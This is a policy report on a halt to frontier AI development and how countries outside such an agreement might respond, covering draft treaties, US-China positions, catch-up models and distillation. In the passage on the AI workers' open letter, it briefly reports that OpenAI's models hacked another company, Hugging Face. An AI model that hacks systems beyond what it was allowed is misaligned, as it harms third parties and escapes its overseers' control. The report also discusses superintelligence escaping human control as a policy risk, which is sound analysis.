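# What an AI halt would mean for countries outside the agreement

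## What is an AI halt, and which countries might be outside it?

An AI halt is a stop to developing artificial intelligence models more capable than existing ones. One government could impose it on the companies within its borders, or several could agree on it by treaty. Most supporters want it because they think AI companies are building more powerful systems faster than anyone is learning to control them. They most fear superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at all or nearly all mental tasks. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when more than 1,000 researchers and business leaders signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling for a break of at least six months in training models stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. By the autumn of 2026, members of the US Congress had written a related idea into a bill, and the heads of several leading AI companies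 were publicly asking for slower development.

A halt stops only those who observe it. In this report, a member is a state that has to observe the halt, by treaty or by its own decision, and an outsider is any other state. The most common objection to a halt is that outsiders would continue developing AI and pull ahead. Whether they could depends mainly on the chips they have.

### Models, compute and chips

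A modern AI model is a neural network, a huge set of numbers that computers adjust repeatedly until the network's output fits the examples in its training data. The frontier means the most capable models of the day. Developers and researchers measure the effort of making a model by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. By 2025 about 30 models had passed it, according to a *Summary* of a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that argues for a halt.

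Developers do this arithmetic on specialised chips, and analysts commonly use one of them, Nvidia's H100, as a unit of computing power. One H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve half that rate. At that rate, a developer would need about 2,300 H100s running continuously to finish 10^25 operations in 100 days.

Such chips are hard to make, and hard to hide in those numbers. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, on machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. A government with access to those three companies could see most of the world's supply at its source. Once sold, thousands of chips in one place need a large building and a lot of electricity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the full text of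 MIRI's draft, proposes finding existing chips by combining supply-chain records, power consumption, intelligence work, inspections and whistleblowers.

A country's chip count shows how much training it could do, but not how good the resulting models would be, because researchers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same compute. Inspectors can't count these methods, which spread through papers and the people who know them.

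### Halting, pacing and banning use

People use the word "pause" for several policies. Here, a halt means that developers stop training stronger models but existing ones stay in service. Programmers, hospitals and armies could keep using the AI they have, and companies could keep building products with it. A short Semafor comment on one of the proposals argues that today's models are enough for years of innovation and growth, provided companies build the data centres to run them.

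Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, stresses in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing gives companies time to make their models safe and does not mean halting training or technical progress. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, holds that if the alternative is AI research with hardly any people involved, AI capabilities might improve much faster under pacing than they do today.

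A ban on use would go further than a halt by switching off models people already rely on. None of the main proposals includes such a ban.

These differences matter to a country worried about outsiders. A ban on use would take away AI that members already benefit from, while under a halt they would lose only what later models would have added. That loss is zero on the first day and grows with each better model an outsider builds. Under pacing, the outcome depends on how fast members advance compared with outsiders, and a leader that slows down somewhat may still be moving faster than its followers.

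### Four cases

In a *lone halt*, one country stops by itself. Only the United States or China could change much this way, since their companies do most frontier development; a lone British halt would have little effect on the frontier. If the United States stopped, China would be the most important outsider. Its strong laboratories include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, whose downloadable models are nearly as powerful as American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* (2026). Huawei designs AI chips in China and SMIC makes them, but the US government restricts Chinese access to the best foreign chips. Scher and colleagues guess that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

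If the United States halted alone, its allies would also be outside the halt. Taiwan would still have TSMC, the Netherlands would have ASML, and South Korea would have the companies that make much of the world's high-speed memory, which AI chips need. Britain has Google DeepMind's London researchers, though a US law might apply to them because their employer is American. France has Mistral, a smaller developer. American researchers who wanted to continue their work could look for jobs in any of these countries.

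In an *allied halt*, the United States brings in those countries, along with Japan and most of Europe. The main outsiders are China, Russia, India and the Gulf states. The Gulf states have money and energy for data centres but buy their chips abroad. India has many engineers but no frontier AI laboratory. The members control the whole supply chain from ASML through TSMC to Nvidia. Outsiders would keep the chips they already own, but for more they would depend on smuggling and on whatever Huawei and SMIC could produce.

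A *US-China halt* binds only the two leading AI powers. The countries outside it are mostly middle-sized, rich and friendly to one side or the other: Britain, France, Canada, Israel, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states. They have capable researchers and some computing power, and two of the companies essential to chipmaking, TSMC and ASML, are in Taiwan and the Netherlands. But the best chip designs are American. Scher and colleagues expect that the next developer would reach the frontier "likely in a couple of years" if the two powers did nothing to enforce the halt elsewhere.

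In a *near-universal halt*, almost every state takes part. North Korea is an obvious candidate to be one of the few holdouts, but it has few chips and no known frontier laboratory. A secret project inside a member state, with better engineers and more hardware, may well be a larger worry than any outsider.

No official register lists AI chips by country, so the holdings in these cases are not known exactly. IFP is still urging the US export-control agency to track sales of American chips. Anyone negotiating a halt would first have to find out what chips the countries outside it own.

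### The main proposals

MIRI's draft, published in November 2025, is the strictest and most exact. It would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to report its code, data and planned compute, and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to post-training, the further training of an already trained model. Members would also have to move any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 of hardware at 2025 prices) into monitored facilities.

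The upper limit of 10^24 FLOP is low. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that much. So the draft would leave existing models in use but forbid anyone from training similar ones by the same methods. The 16-chip rule fits the training limits because 16 H100s working at half their top speed would reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach 10^24. Better algorithms would erode that margin, so the draft also restricts research on more efficient training.

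The United States and China would run the agreement through a council that decides by unanimous consent. Other states would join later in response to benefits or sanctions. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released its Plan A in *AI 2040*, a year-by-year story about what the group thinks governments should do. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the old ones, and move them all into data centres that each side can audit. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), a blog post by a writer who contributed some of the text, reports the group's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Under the deal, both countries continue developing AI below a capability ceiling,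 which they raise at the same rate. Around 2035 they stop, with AI at about the level of the best human experts, and wait until 2040 to go on to superintelligence. In this report's terms, Plan A is several years of pacing followed by a halt.

MIRI and Plan A disagree less about third countries than they seem to. Scher and colleagues think one of these countries would take over the race within a few years of a US-China halt, while Astral Codex Ten calls their inclusion in Plan A "a nice gesture", saying that no other country can do much with AI anyway. But MIRI's estimate is for a deal that the US and China don't enforce elsewhere, whereas under Plan A they control nearly all the chips. The main difference is over research. MIRI would restrict the most dangerous research, while Plan A would make all AI research public, so a country outside the deal would know the methods and be held back only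 by the shortage of chips.

Employees of AI companies made a much more modest request in their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which appeared in July with more than 1,100 signatures and later passed 1,300. Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (2026), report that the signers came from nearly a dozen firms and published the letter days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, Hugging Face. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down, because, they said, every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. In IFP's attempt to make the idea concrete, governments would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated AI research, and a company that crossed one would have incentives to shift its chips and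 staff to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely.

Amodei's essay of September 2026 goes further than the letter by calling for a slowdown now. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has promised to do this whatever its rivals decide. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call within days, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* (2026). The second step is a milder version of an allied halt, with China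 outside it. Amodei wants to keep China from overtaking by tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and by guarding models against theft and copying.

The closest proposal to a halt by one country alone is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026 and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez sponsored in the House. It would forbid building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States until Congress passes laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, share the gains from AI with workers, and protect the neighbours of data centres from higher bills and pollution. Sanders's office presented this as a "pause to the development of AI", which is only partly right. The bill does not limit training, so a company could keep making stronger models with the chips it already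 has. But it would hold back ordinary use of AI, which also needs new data centres.

A less noticed section of the bill would prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for large-scale AI training and use, to any country without comparable laws. At present, that would cover nearly every country, including allies.

The Los Angeles Times, in *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026), judged the bill unlikely to advance, and most lawmakers of both parties rejected the idea. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum called such a moratorium a "surrender flag" to China, and the Democratic senator John Fetterman agreed. But in November 2026, after heavy Republican losses in the midterm elections, the Republican senator Josh Hawley urged colleagues to pass a data centre moratorium of their own, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national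 data center moratorium?* (2026). The complaints behind these efforts are largely about electricity prices, noise and water, so the United States could adopt a kind of halt on its own for reasons that have little to do with superintelligence.

### Where governments stand

No government has committed to a halt. The clearest refusal came from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who also manages the administration's dealings with China on AI. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said on 8 September 2026, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). At the same event he said that if China pulled away in AI "nothing else would matter", including the large US defence budget. Later that month he told a House committee that the United States has a substantial lead in advanced chips and must keep them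 from other countries, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

Taken literally, Bessent's reason for not pausing would no longer apply if China agreed to stop. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, notes this and says Chinese cooperation might or might not change the American position. President Donald Trump has given some reason to think it would not. He warned in August that public anger at data centres could give China the advantage, and in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because they might cause the United States to lose its leadership.

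Even so, the US government already restricts American developers. The Center for American Progress describes an unpublished licensing system under which officials kept two Anthropic models off the market for weeks. The system exempts Chinese models that anyone can download. American companies therefore face limits that their foreign competitors do not, a small-scale version of what critics of a halt warn about.

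China's position is less clear. President Xi Jinping has said that AI must always remain under human control and has expressed some openness to international cooperation. In a post before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV called for separating genuine security threats from technological competition and demanded that the United States first show that any rules bind its own companies. Many observers took the post as a statement of Chinese terms. Beijing regards American chip controls as an attempt to hold China back, so it might see a halt that left those controls in place as another such attempt.

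The talks have produced little that would affect the pace of AI development. When Trump and Xi met at the White House in September 2026, they agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. In a November speech, ahead of another meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report. The dialogue involves no commitment to slow development, according to another report on the speech, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

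### The objection about outsiders

Bessent's remark summarizes a serious argument. If AI is going to determine which countries are rich and militarily secure, a lead in AI is worth more than almost anything a country could get by giving it up. The American lead is a matter of months. A halt would not slow the countries outside it, and they could still study and copy the members' existing models. Before long, the most capable AI in the world would belong to a country that had declined to stop, perhaps because it worried less about the risks. If advocates of a halt are right that superintelligence could escape human control, the halt would only delay the danger a little, and less careful developers would be the ones to create it. If the advocates are wrong, the members would have given up their lead for nothing.

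Advocates of a halt accept much of this. Scher and colleagues say that a halt must extend to all countries, because otherwise the less cautious ones will continue. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* complains that critics keep refuting a unilateral pause that "almost nobody" proposes, and cites three prominent advocates. The campaign group PauseAI asks for a treaty that China must sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of a halt, wants enough major powers to declare that they are willing to halt so that none is left at a disadvantage. David Krueger, who spoke at recent protests, describes company leaders agreeing to conditional pauses first, then the United States and China, and then the rest of the world.

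The post challenges critics to name anyone who wants the United States to stop alone. The closest example is the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, which would take effect immediately whatever China did. The bill's findings cite Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as favouring a slowdown or pause, but both had done so on the condition that other countries do the same.

So the objection is strong against a halt by one country and weaker against a mutual halt, where the main rival also stops. It still applies to a mutual halt because China might refuse to sign, or sign and cheat. A deal between only the two leading countries would also leave every other country outside. Some of those countries have good laboratories and would have good reason to consider what they could do in a couple of years while the leaders were halted.

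## If the leading country stopped alone, how soon would others catch up?

If the United States halted alone, it would stay ahead until another country, most likely China, reached the level at which American companies had stopped. The number of months this would take is the catch-up time. It is different from the raw lead, which is how many months ago the leader was where the follower is now. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls the raw lead the backward-looking gap and the catch-up time the forward-looking gap. Published estimates usually give the raw lead, because anyone can calculate it from past test scores. The catch-up time is a forecast that depends on the follower's chips, its researchers and how much it has been learning from the leader.

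A country six months behind would need six months to catch up if it has been keeping pace by its own efforts. It would need longer if it has kept up largely by copying the leader, because it would slow down as it ran out of things to copy.

### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found in mid-2026 that the leading downloadable Chinese models matched American models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, that gap was six to ten months. The Chinese company Moonshot AI said that its Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was comparable to the best American models. Chris McGuire said in a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations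 that a joint assessment by the American and British governments put it about six months behind in cyber capabilities.

These estimates probably understate the American lead, because they rely on release dates. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. An analysis published in December 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, adds about two months to the lead to account for this difference.

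The gap also seems to have grown during the autumn. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that it could reach nine months, now that Chinese companies are finding it harder to rent American chips abroad and to copy American models. On one index of test results, the best public American model scored 65 in November and the best Chinese one 47. In July, by contrast, Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference in benchmark scores at a record low of 6%, compared with 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. A percentage difference in scores does not translate directly into months, but the swing shows how much a single good release can change the gap.

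A raw lead of six or seven months, or eight or nine with unreleased models, is therefore a fair summary.

### Why catching up can take longer than the lead

A follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, the flow of methods, data and model outputs from the leader. The best-known form of diffusion is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider close behind another faces less wind. A company a few months behind can also get techniques that others have already tested by reading about them, hiring people who know them, or stealing them. And it can buy training data for less than the leading companies paid earlier.

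Diffusion helps a follower most when it is far behind and has much to copy, and the benefit disappears once it catches up. Economist Li Gan turned this idea into a formula in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026).

Let G be the gap in capability between the two countries. Let a be the capability that the follower adds each month through its own research, and d the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Once the leader has halted, the gap shrinks at the rate

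a + dG

per month. Own research removes a fixed amount, and diffusion removes a fixed share of what is left. It follows that the quantity G + a/d decays at the constant rate d, in the way that a radioactive sample does: after t months, it is e^(−dt) times what it was at the start. If the gap was G₀ at the halt, the follower draws level when this quantity has fallen from G₀ + a/d to a/d. That is a fall by a factor of 1 + dG₀/a. Gan writes u for dG₀/a, which is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. The catch-up time is then

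T* = ln(1 + u) / d

To compare this with the raw lead, suppose that the follower was keeping pace just before the halt. Both countries were then moving at speed a + dG₀, so the leader had passed the follower's present level G₀/(a + dG₀) months earlier. Dividing one time by the other gives

T* / raw lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

When u is close to zero, this ratio is 1. It rises without limit as u grows.

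For example, with a raw lead of six months and u = 3.9, the ratio is 4.9 × 1.59 / 3.9, or almost exactly 2, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up. This value of u means that diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress and its own research supplies 20%. The table tracks the catch-up, with one unit of capability equal to one month of progress at the old pace.

| Months after the halt | Gap left | Follower's speed (units per month) |
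|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.20 |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. Without diffusion, it would have been keeping pace through its own research alone, so the halt would not have slowed it and it would have caught up after six months.

Gan, however, assumed the 12 months rather than deriving them. The figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which in August 2026 put the raw lead at four to eight months and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up after an American halt. Gan ran the formula backwards from those two estimates and found that diffusion would have to supply 94% of Chinese progress if the raw lead is four months, and 58% if it is eight. The share is 81% in the fuller version of the model,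 which assumes that AI speeds up research, that computing power doubles every six months, and that a country needs four times the research compute to go twice as fast. The formula therefore shows that China could catch up in a year if it depends this heavily on diffusion, but it doesn't establish whether China does.

### How much does China owe to American models?

Chinese companies distil on a large scale. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five of them had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The technique also works. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its own strongest model, the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

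Distilled models, which are trained on a stronger model's outputs, usually perform somewhat worse than that model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on a hard mathematics competition, with smaller models distilled from it. The largest scored 72.6% and the smallest 28.9%. After reviewing several such cases, Epoch weakly concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a company needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities, though probably not ten-fold. Epoch thinks copying methods helps less with catching up. Rivals reproduced OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, but knowledge also flows from the poorer companies to the richer ones, so copying does little to narrow the gap between them.

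IFP has made the most direct estimate of how much distillation helps China, and the ChinaTalk analysis builds on it. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, that advantage should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. Using evidence such as the DeepSeek experiments, IFP estimates that distillation shortens this lead by about 6.5 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says that this is equivalent to giving the Chinese companies four times as many chips. That is consistent with the other figures, because a 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, two doublings are worth 6.5.

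According to ChinaTalk, the true benefit is probably larger, since distillation is only one kind of drafting. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted in the Hindustan Times, also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. But these estimates are not very independent, because they draw on the same few experiments. The value of a compute advantage is also uncertain. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, which is more than IFP's rate implies.

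There is also good evidence of original Chinese work. Moonshot had roughly 300 employees when it released Kimi K3. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought its results "impossible to explain through distillation alone", as The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reported. Moonshot attributes the gains to changes in the model's architecture, not distillation. But the White House says Moonshot trained the model on banned American chips in Thailand and used data taken illicitly from American laboratories. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that distillation campaigns do not fully explain Chinese progress, though he still wanted the government to prevent them.

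This is consistent with IFP's estimate, which allows for a large contribution from Chinese research. It is harder to reconcile with the 80% in Gan's example, though Gan counts much more than distillation as diffusion.

Another problem is that the formula holds the follower's own research constant. Chinese companies distil partly because it is quick and cheap. If American models stopped improving, these companies could move people and chips to original work. Some already want to. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. Press reports attributed the ban partly to fear of Washington, but according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, Zhang also argued that distillation could at best close the gap and would make it difficult to get ahead.

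The same essay gives a reason to expect the opposite. Much of what Chinese laboratories take from American ones is a sense of what to build. Someone familiar with DeepSeek said that without ChatGPT the company would probably be working on self-driving cars by now. A halt wouldn't remove this guidance at once, because the existing American models would still show what was possible. But a Chinese company that caught up with those models would then have to choose its own direction.

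### Six months, nine or twelve?

IFP's figures allow a rough check on the catch-up time. If American compute puts China 13 months behind before any distillation, China's own efforts would bring it to today's American level in about 13 months, provided its computing power grew as fast as America's had. Distillation has already cut the gap to about six or seven months, and China could still copy the existing American models. So it should need less than 13 months, but more than six or seven unless its own research sped up. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a year is near the top of that range.

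Gan's model also gives a shorter catch-up time when the follower is more like the real China. In the main example, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace, which is what 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow under Gan's rule that research speed grows with the square root of compute. If China has one-sixteenth of American compute, or about 6%, its own research would run at a quarter of the American pace. Gan reports a similar case in which the follower's own research runs at 27% of the leader's pace, diffusion supplies 61% of its progress, and it catches up in 9.1 months.

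Catch-up time can also be estimated from how quickly the compute needed to match a given model falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that it has been falling by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. At those rates, a country with one-sixteenth of the leader's compute could match a frozen frontier in eight to 12 months, even if it got no new chips. Catching up may take longer after a halt, because the companies that set those records worked while the frontier was moving, and many could learn from models better than the ones they were trying to match. A country trying to match the frozen frontier would have no better model to learn from. The same caveat applies to a finding by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that the time open models take to catch up with the first closed model of a generation has halved with each generation.

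Scher and colleagues' guess that China would catch up in about six months is roughly equal to the raw lead. It would be correct if Chinese companies were keeping pace entirely through their own research, which few people who have studied the question believe. But catching up could also take less time. In Gan's scenario, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, and uses it at full speed, catches up in 4.4 months without help. China is far from that position today, and its companies depend on American chips for much of the compute they have.

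If the United States alone halted now, other countries would catch up in what seems likely to be nine months to a year, and perhaps two months later if the halt froze unreleased models that Chinese companies had never been able to query. This best estimate rests on a few distillation experiments and some arithmetic, because no frontier developer has ever stopped while others continued.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

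In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei as saying that if democracies slow down by more than the length of their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. This would be true if the follower made all its progress independently, because each month of progress the leader gave up would then shorten its lead by a month.

A follower that relies on diffusion slows down when the leader does. Suppose that the leader continues at a steady speed v. The gap now grows by v each month and shrinks by a + dG, so it moves towards the level

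(v − a) / d

at which the two balance. If v is at least as large as a, that level is zero or more, and the follower never overtakes. If v is smaller than a, the follower will overtake eventually, unless the leader first reaches whatever goal ends the race. The threshold is therefore the speed of the follower's own research. In the six-month example this is about a fifth of the old pace, so the leader could go at any speed above that for as long as it liked and still be in front.

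If the leader slowed to half its old pace, though, its lead would shrink from six units towards about 2.2. If it then halted, the follower would need less than seven months to catch up, instead of 12. Slowing down today would therefore shorten the time a government could halt later, when models are more dangerous, before others caught up.

In the fuller model, the leader spends half of its compute on capability research at full speed, and could cut that share to 0.86% without ever losing the lead. If it cut the share to 0.5%, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months. The threshold is this low because the follower in Gan's model is weak. If the follower's own research ran at a quarter of the leader's pace, the same formula would give a threshold of about 3%, which is still a very large cut.

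ChinaTalk's analysis reaches a similar conclusion about two kinds of slowdown an American government might choose. In one, the government limits what companies can put into research, such as compute or the use of AI to automate the work. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so giving up a large share of compute sets companies back less than one might expect. At IFP's rate, American laboratories that gave up half of their research compute would lose a little over three months. ChinaTalk expects that under such limits the United States would lose a good part of its lead, but probably not all of it.

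In the other version, companies keep building at full speed but test each model for longer before release. If American laboratories delayed their models by six months, Chinese ones would lose about six months of new models to learn from. The relative quality of the models on the market might hardly change, and the true gap in capabilities could even widen. But this isn't pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the companies. The delay also doesn't address accidents that happen before release, or AI that helps design its successors.

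### Rules that can backfire

How a country slows down may matter as much as how much it slows down. The AI Futures Project proposes several rules for American companies. One would reserve most of their compute for customers and safety research. Another would let them use only older models, perhaps nine months old, to automate AI research. Under a third, outside assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum. The project prefers this last rule, partly because it would slow companies most in the late stages, when their models are most dangerous.

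Gan simulated these rules for a leader with a rival racing behind it. The simulation covers a takeoff, the period from AI that can do all of a software engineer's work to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. At full speed, a takeoff lasts 18 months. The danger rises with the capability of the models in use and with how fast developers train stronger ones, and it falls as developers learn more about safety. Gan adopts the AI Futures Project's illustrative figure of a 75% chance of catastrophe in a full-speed takeoff. He assumes that three-quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the capability scale, which a full-speed takeoff covers in only its last three months. The rival learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed.

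With no rival, the risk limit cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the rule about older models cuts it to 68%. Each raises the chance of catastrophe when there is a rival. The table shows the chance that either country causes a catastrophe, under two assumptions about how the race ends.

| What the leader does | Danger ends when the first country finishes | Each country continues until it finishes |
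|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Limits monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for research | 87% | 97% |
| Gives 5% of compute to capability research, 25% to safety | 41% | 86% |
| Halts for 12 months, with the freed compute going to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Halts for 12 months, with all compute going to customers | 71% | 96% |

The first two rules do badly because they slow the leader just when its models are most dangerous, so the world spends longer with those models. Meanwhile the rival, which has not been slowed, catches up with equally powerful models and knows less about how to control them. The rival's share of the total rises from 13 percentage points in a full-speed race to 47 under the risk limit. Fixed shares of compute spread the delay over the whole period, so the leader gets more of its extra time while the models are still fairly safe.

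This is a real objection to the AI Futures Project's preferred rule. The group partly anticipates it, noting that where protection against theft and distillation is weak, it may be better to spend the extra time at lower levels of capability. But the result depends on the first column's assumption that the winner somehow ends the danger from the loser, for instance by a defensive intervention. In the second column, the risk limit does not change the danger, and the rule about older models lowers it slightly. Almost every entry in that column is close to certain disaster, because the follower finishes its own reckless takeoff whatever the leader does.

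Gan says the percentages illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. The comparison between the two 12-month halts is probably more reliable. Both delay the leader by the same amount, but one cuts the chance of catastrophe by 51 percentage points and the other by nine. Companies learn much less about safety in a year if they only serve customers than if they move their research compute to safety work. The best moment to halt also depends on the speed of takeoff. If takeoff lasted 36 months, the leader would do best to wait almost 15 months before halting, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 49%.

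### Could a few months be decisive?

David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser, argued that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". The second claim would be right if AI began to do most AI research. In Gan's full-speed takeoff, the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half takes three. A country six months behind would have slightly weaker models for most of that time, until the leader covered the second half of the scale in the last three months.

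Epoch judged in April 2026 that AI was noticeably helping AI research but not yet transforming it. It expected AI to do so within a few years, and thought this could widen the gap between countries even if their shares of the world's chips stayed the same, since the company with the best models would have the best research assistants. A leader that halted in the middle of this process would give up more than one that halted today. Catching up to that leader would also be more dangerous, because a Chinese company that matched an AI capable of automating research could use its own AI to keep advancing.

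A rival that caught up would then have to continue with fewer chips and nobody to learn from. Gan works through a case in which the leader halts for three years while its rival carries on. The rival passes the leader's frozen level after about a year. Even so, the leader reaches the top of the capability scale first, less than four months after it restarts. Its computing power has doubled every six months during the halt, reaching 64 times its starting level. The rival, once in front, has advanced at only 13% of the pace the leader would manage from the same position.

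This depends heavily on American companies continuing to buy chips at the old rate for three years without being allowed to train better models on them. Investors might well refuse. The rival would also have the best AI in the world for about two years, and if that lead is enough to gain a lasting advantage, being first to the top may not matter much.

Theft could eliminate the delay. A model's weights, the numbers that make it work, are stored in files, and anyone who copies those files has the model. The AI Futures Project says that American companies are far from being able to protect their weights against a determined state. Gan's formula treats diffusion as gradual, so it doesn't account for a gap that closes suddenly. Thieves could also take the unreleased models that Chinese companies cannot distil, which would eliminate the extra two months that those models add to the American lead.

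The risk of theft is not a good argument for racing, though. If American companies hurried to superhuman AI with their present security, China might steal it soon afterwards. The AI Futures Project suggests that a country that slowed down and spent the time on security could end up with a larger lead at the levels of capability that matter most. A stolen copy would also only bring the thief level with the leader. Getting further would take research, which the shortage of chips would still slow.

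The AI Futures Project's main answer to the fear of Chinese dominance is that the United States could start again if that dominance became imminent. To do that, a government would have to judge how much of its lead it can safely lose. Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, found that nobody in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough, and that the implicit answer was always that more would be better. A government that thought this way would find a halt difficult, because the gap closes fastest at the beginning. In the six-month example, the follower makes up more than 40% of the distance in the first three months. An official who assumed that pace would continue would expect China to draw level in a little over seven months. It would actually take 12, so the official might order a restart with most of the available time unused.

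## What could a country outside the halt gain or lose economically?

If the United States halted alone, then for about the first nine months no outsider would have a better model to sell than the existing American ones. After that, a Chinese company might, and its advantage over the frozen American models would grow as long as the halt lasted. If China halted too, a better model could take a couple of years to appear, and the seller would probably come from a rich, middle-sized country. Many of an outsider's gains would therefore come late, while some of its losses would start immediately. This does not count any trade penalties that members might impose.

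### Measuring what moves abroad

Economists who study climate policy use "leakage" for activity that a rule pushes into other countries instead of ending. For a halt, the leakage rate is the share of the activity members give up that moves to countries outside the agreement.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the halt stops members' companies from selling 100 worth of newer models in a year. Their customers instead spend 60 on the same companies' older models and 25 on models from outside the halt, and keep the other 15. The members' companies lose only 40 in revenue, and outsiders gain 25, so leakage is 25%.

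This assumes that outsiders charge what members would have charged for the same work. Chinese models are usually much cheaper, which greatly changes the result. In the second column below, customers move the same work abroad but pay a tenth of the price.

| Where the 100 goes | Outsiders charge the same | Outsiders charge a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Members' older models | 60 | 60 |
| Outsiders' models | 25 | 2.5 |
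| Not spent on AI | 15 | 37.5 |
| Leakage rate by revenue | 25% | 2.5% |

A halt could therefore shift a lot of AI use, but very little revenue, to suppliers in countries outside it. Revenue would help those suppliers pay for chips and research. They would also benefit from the added use, because customers come to depend on a supplier and may give it data.

### The move to Chinese models in 2026

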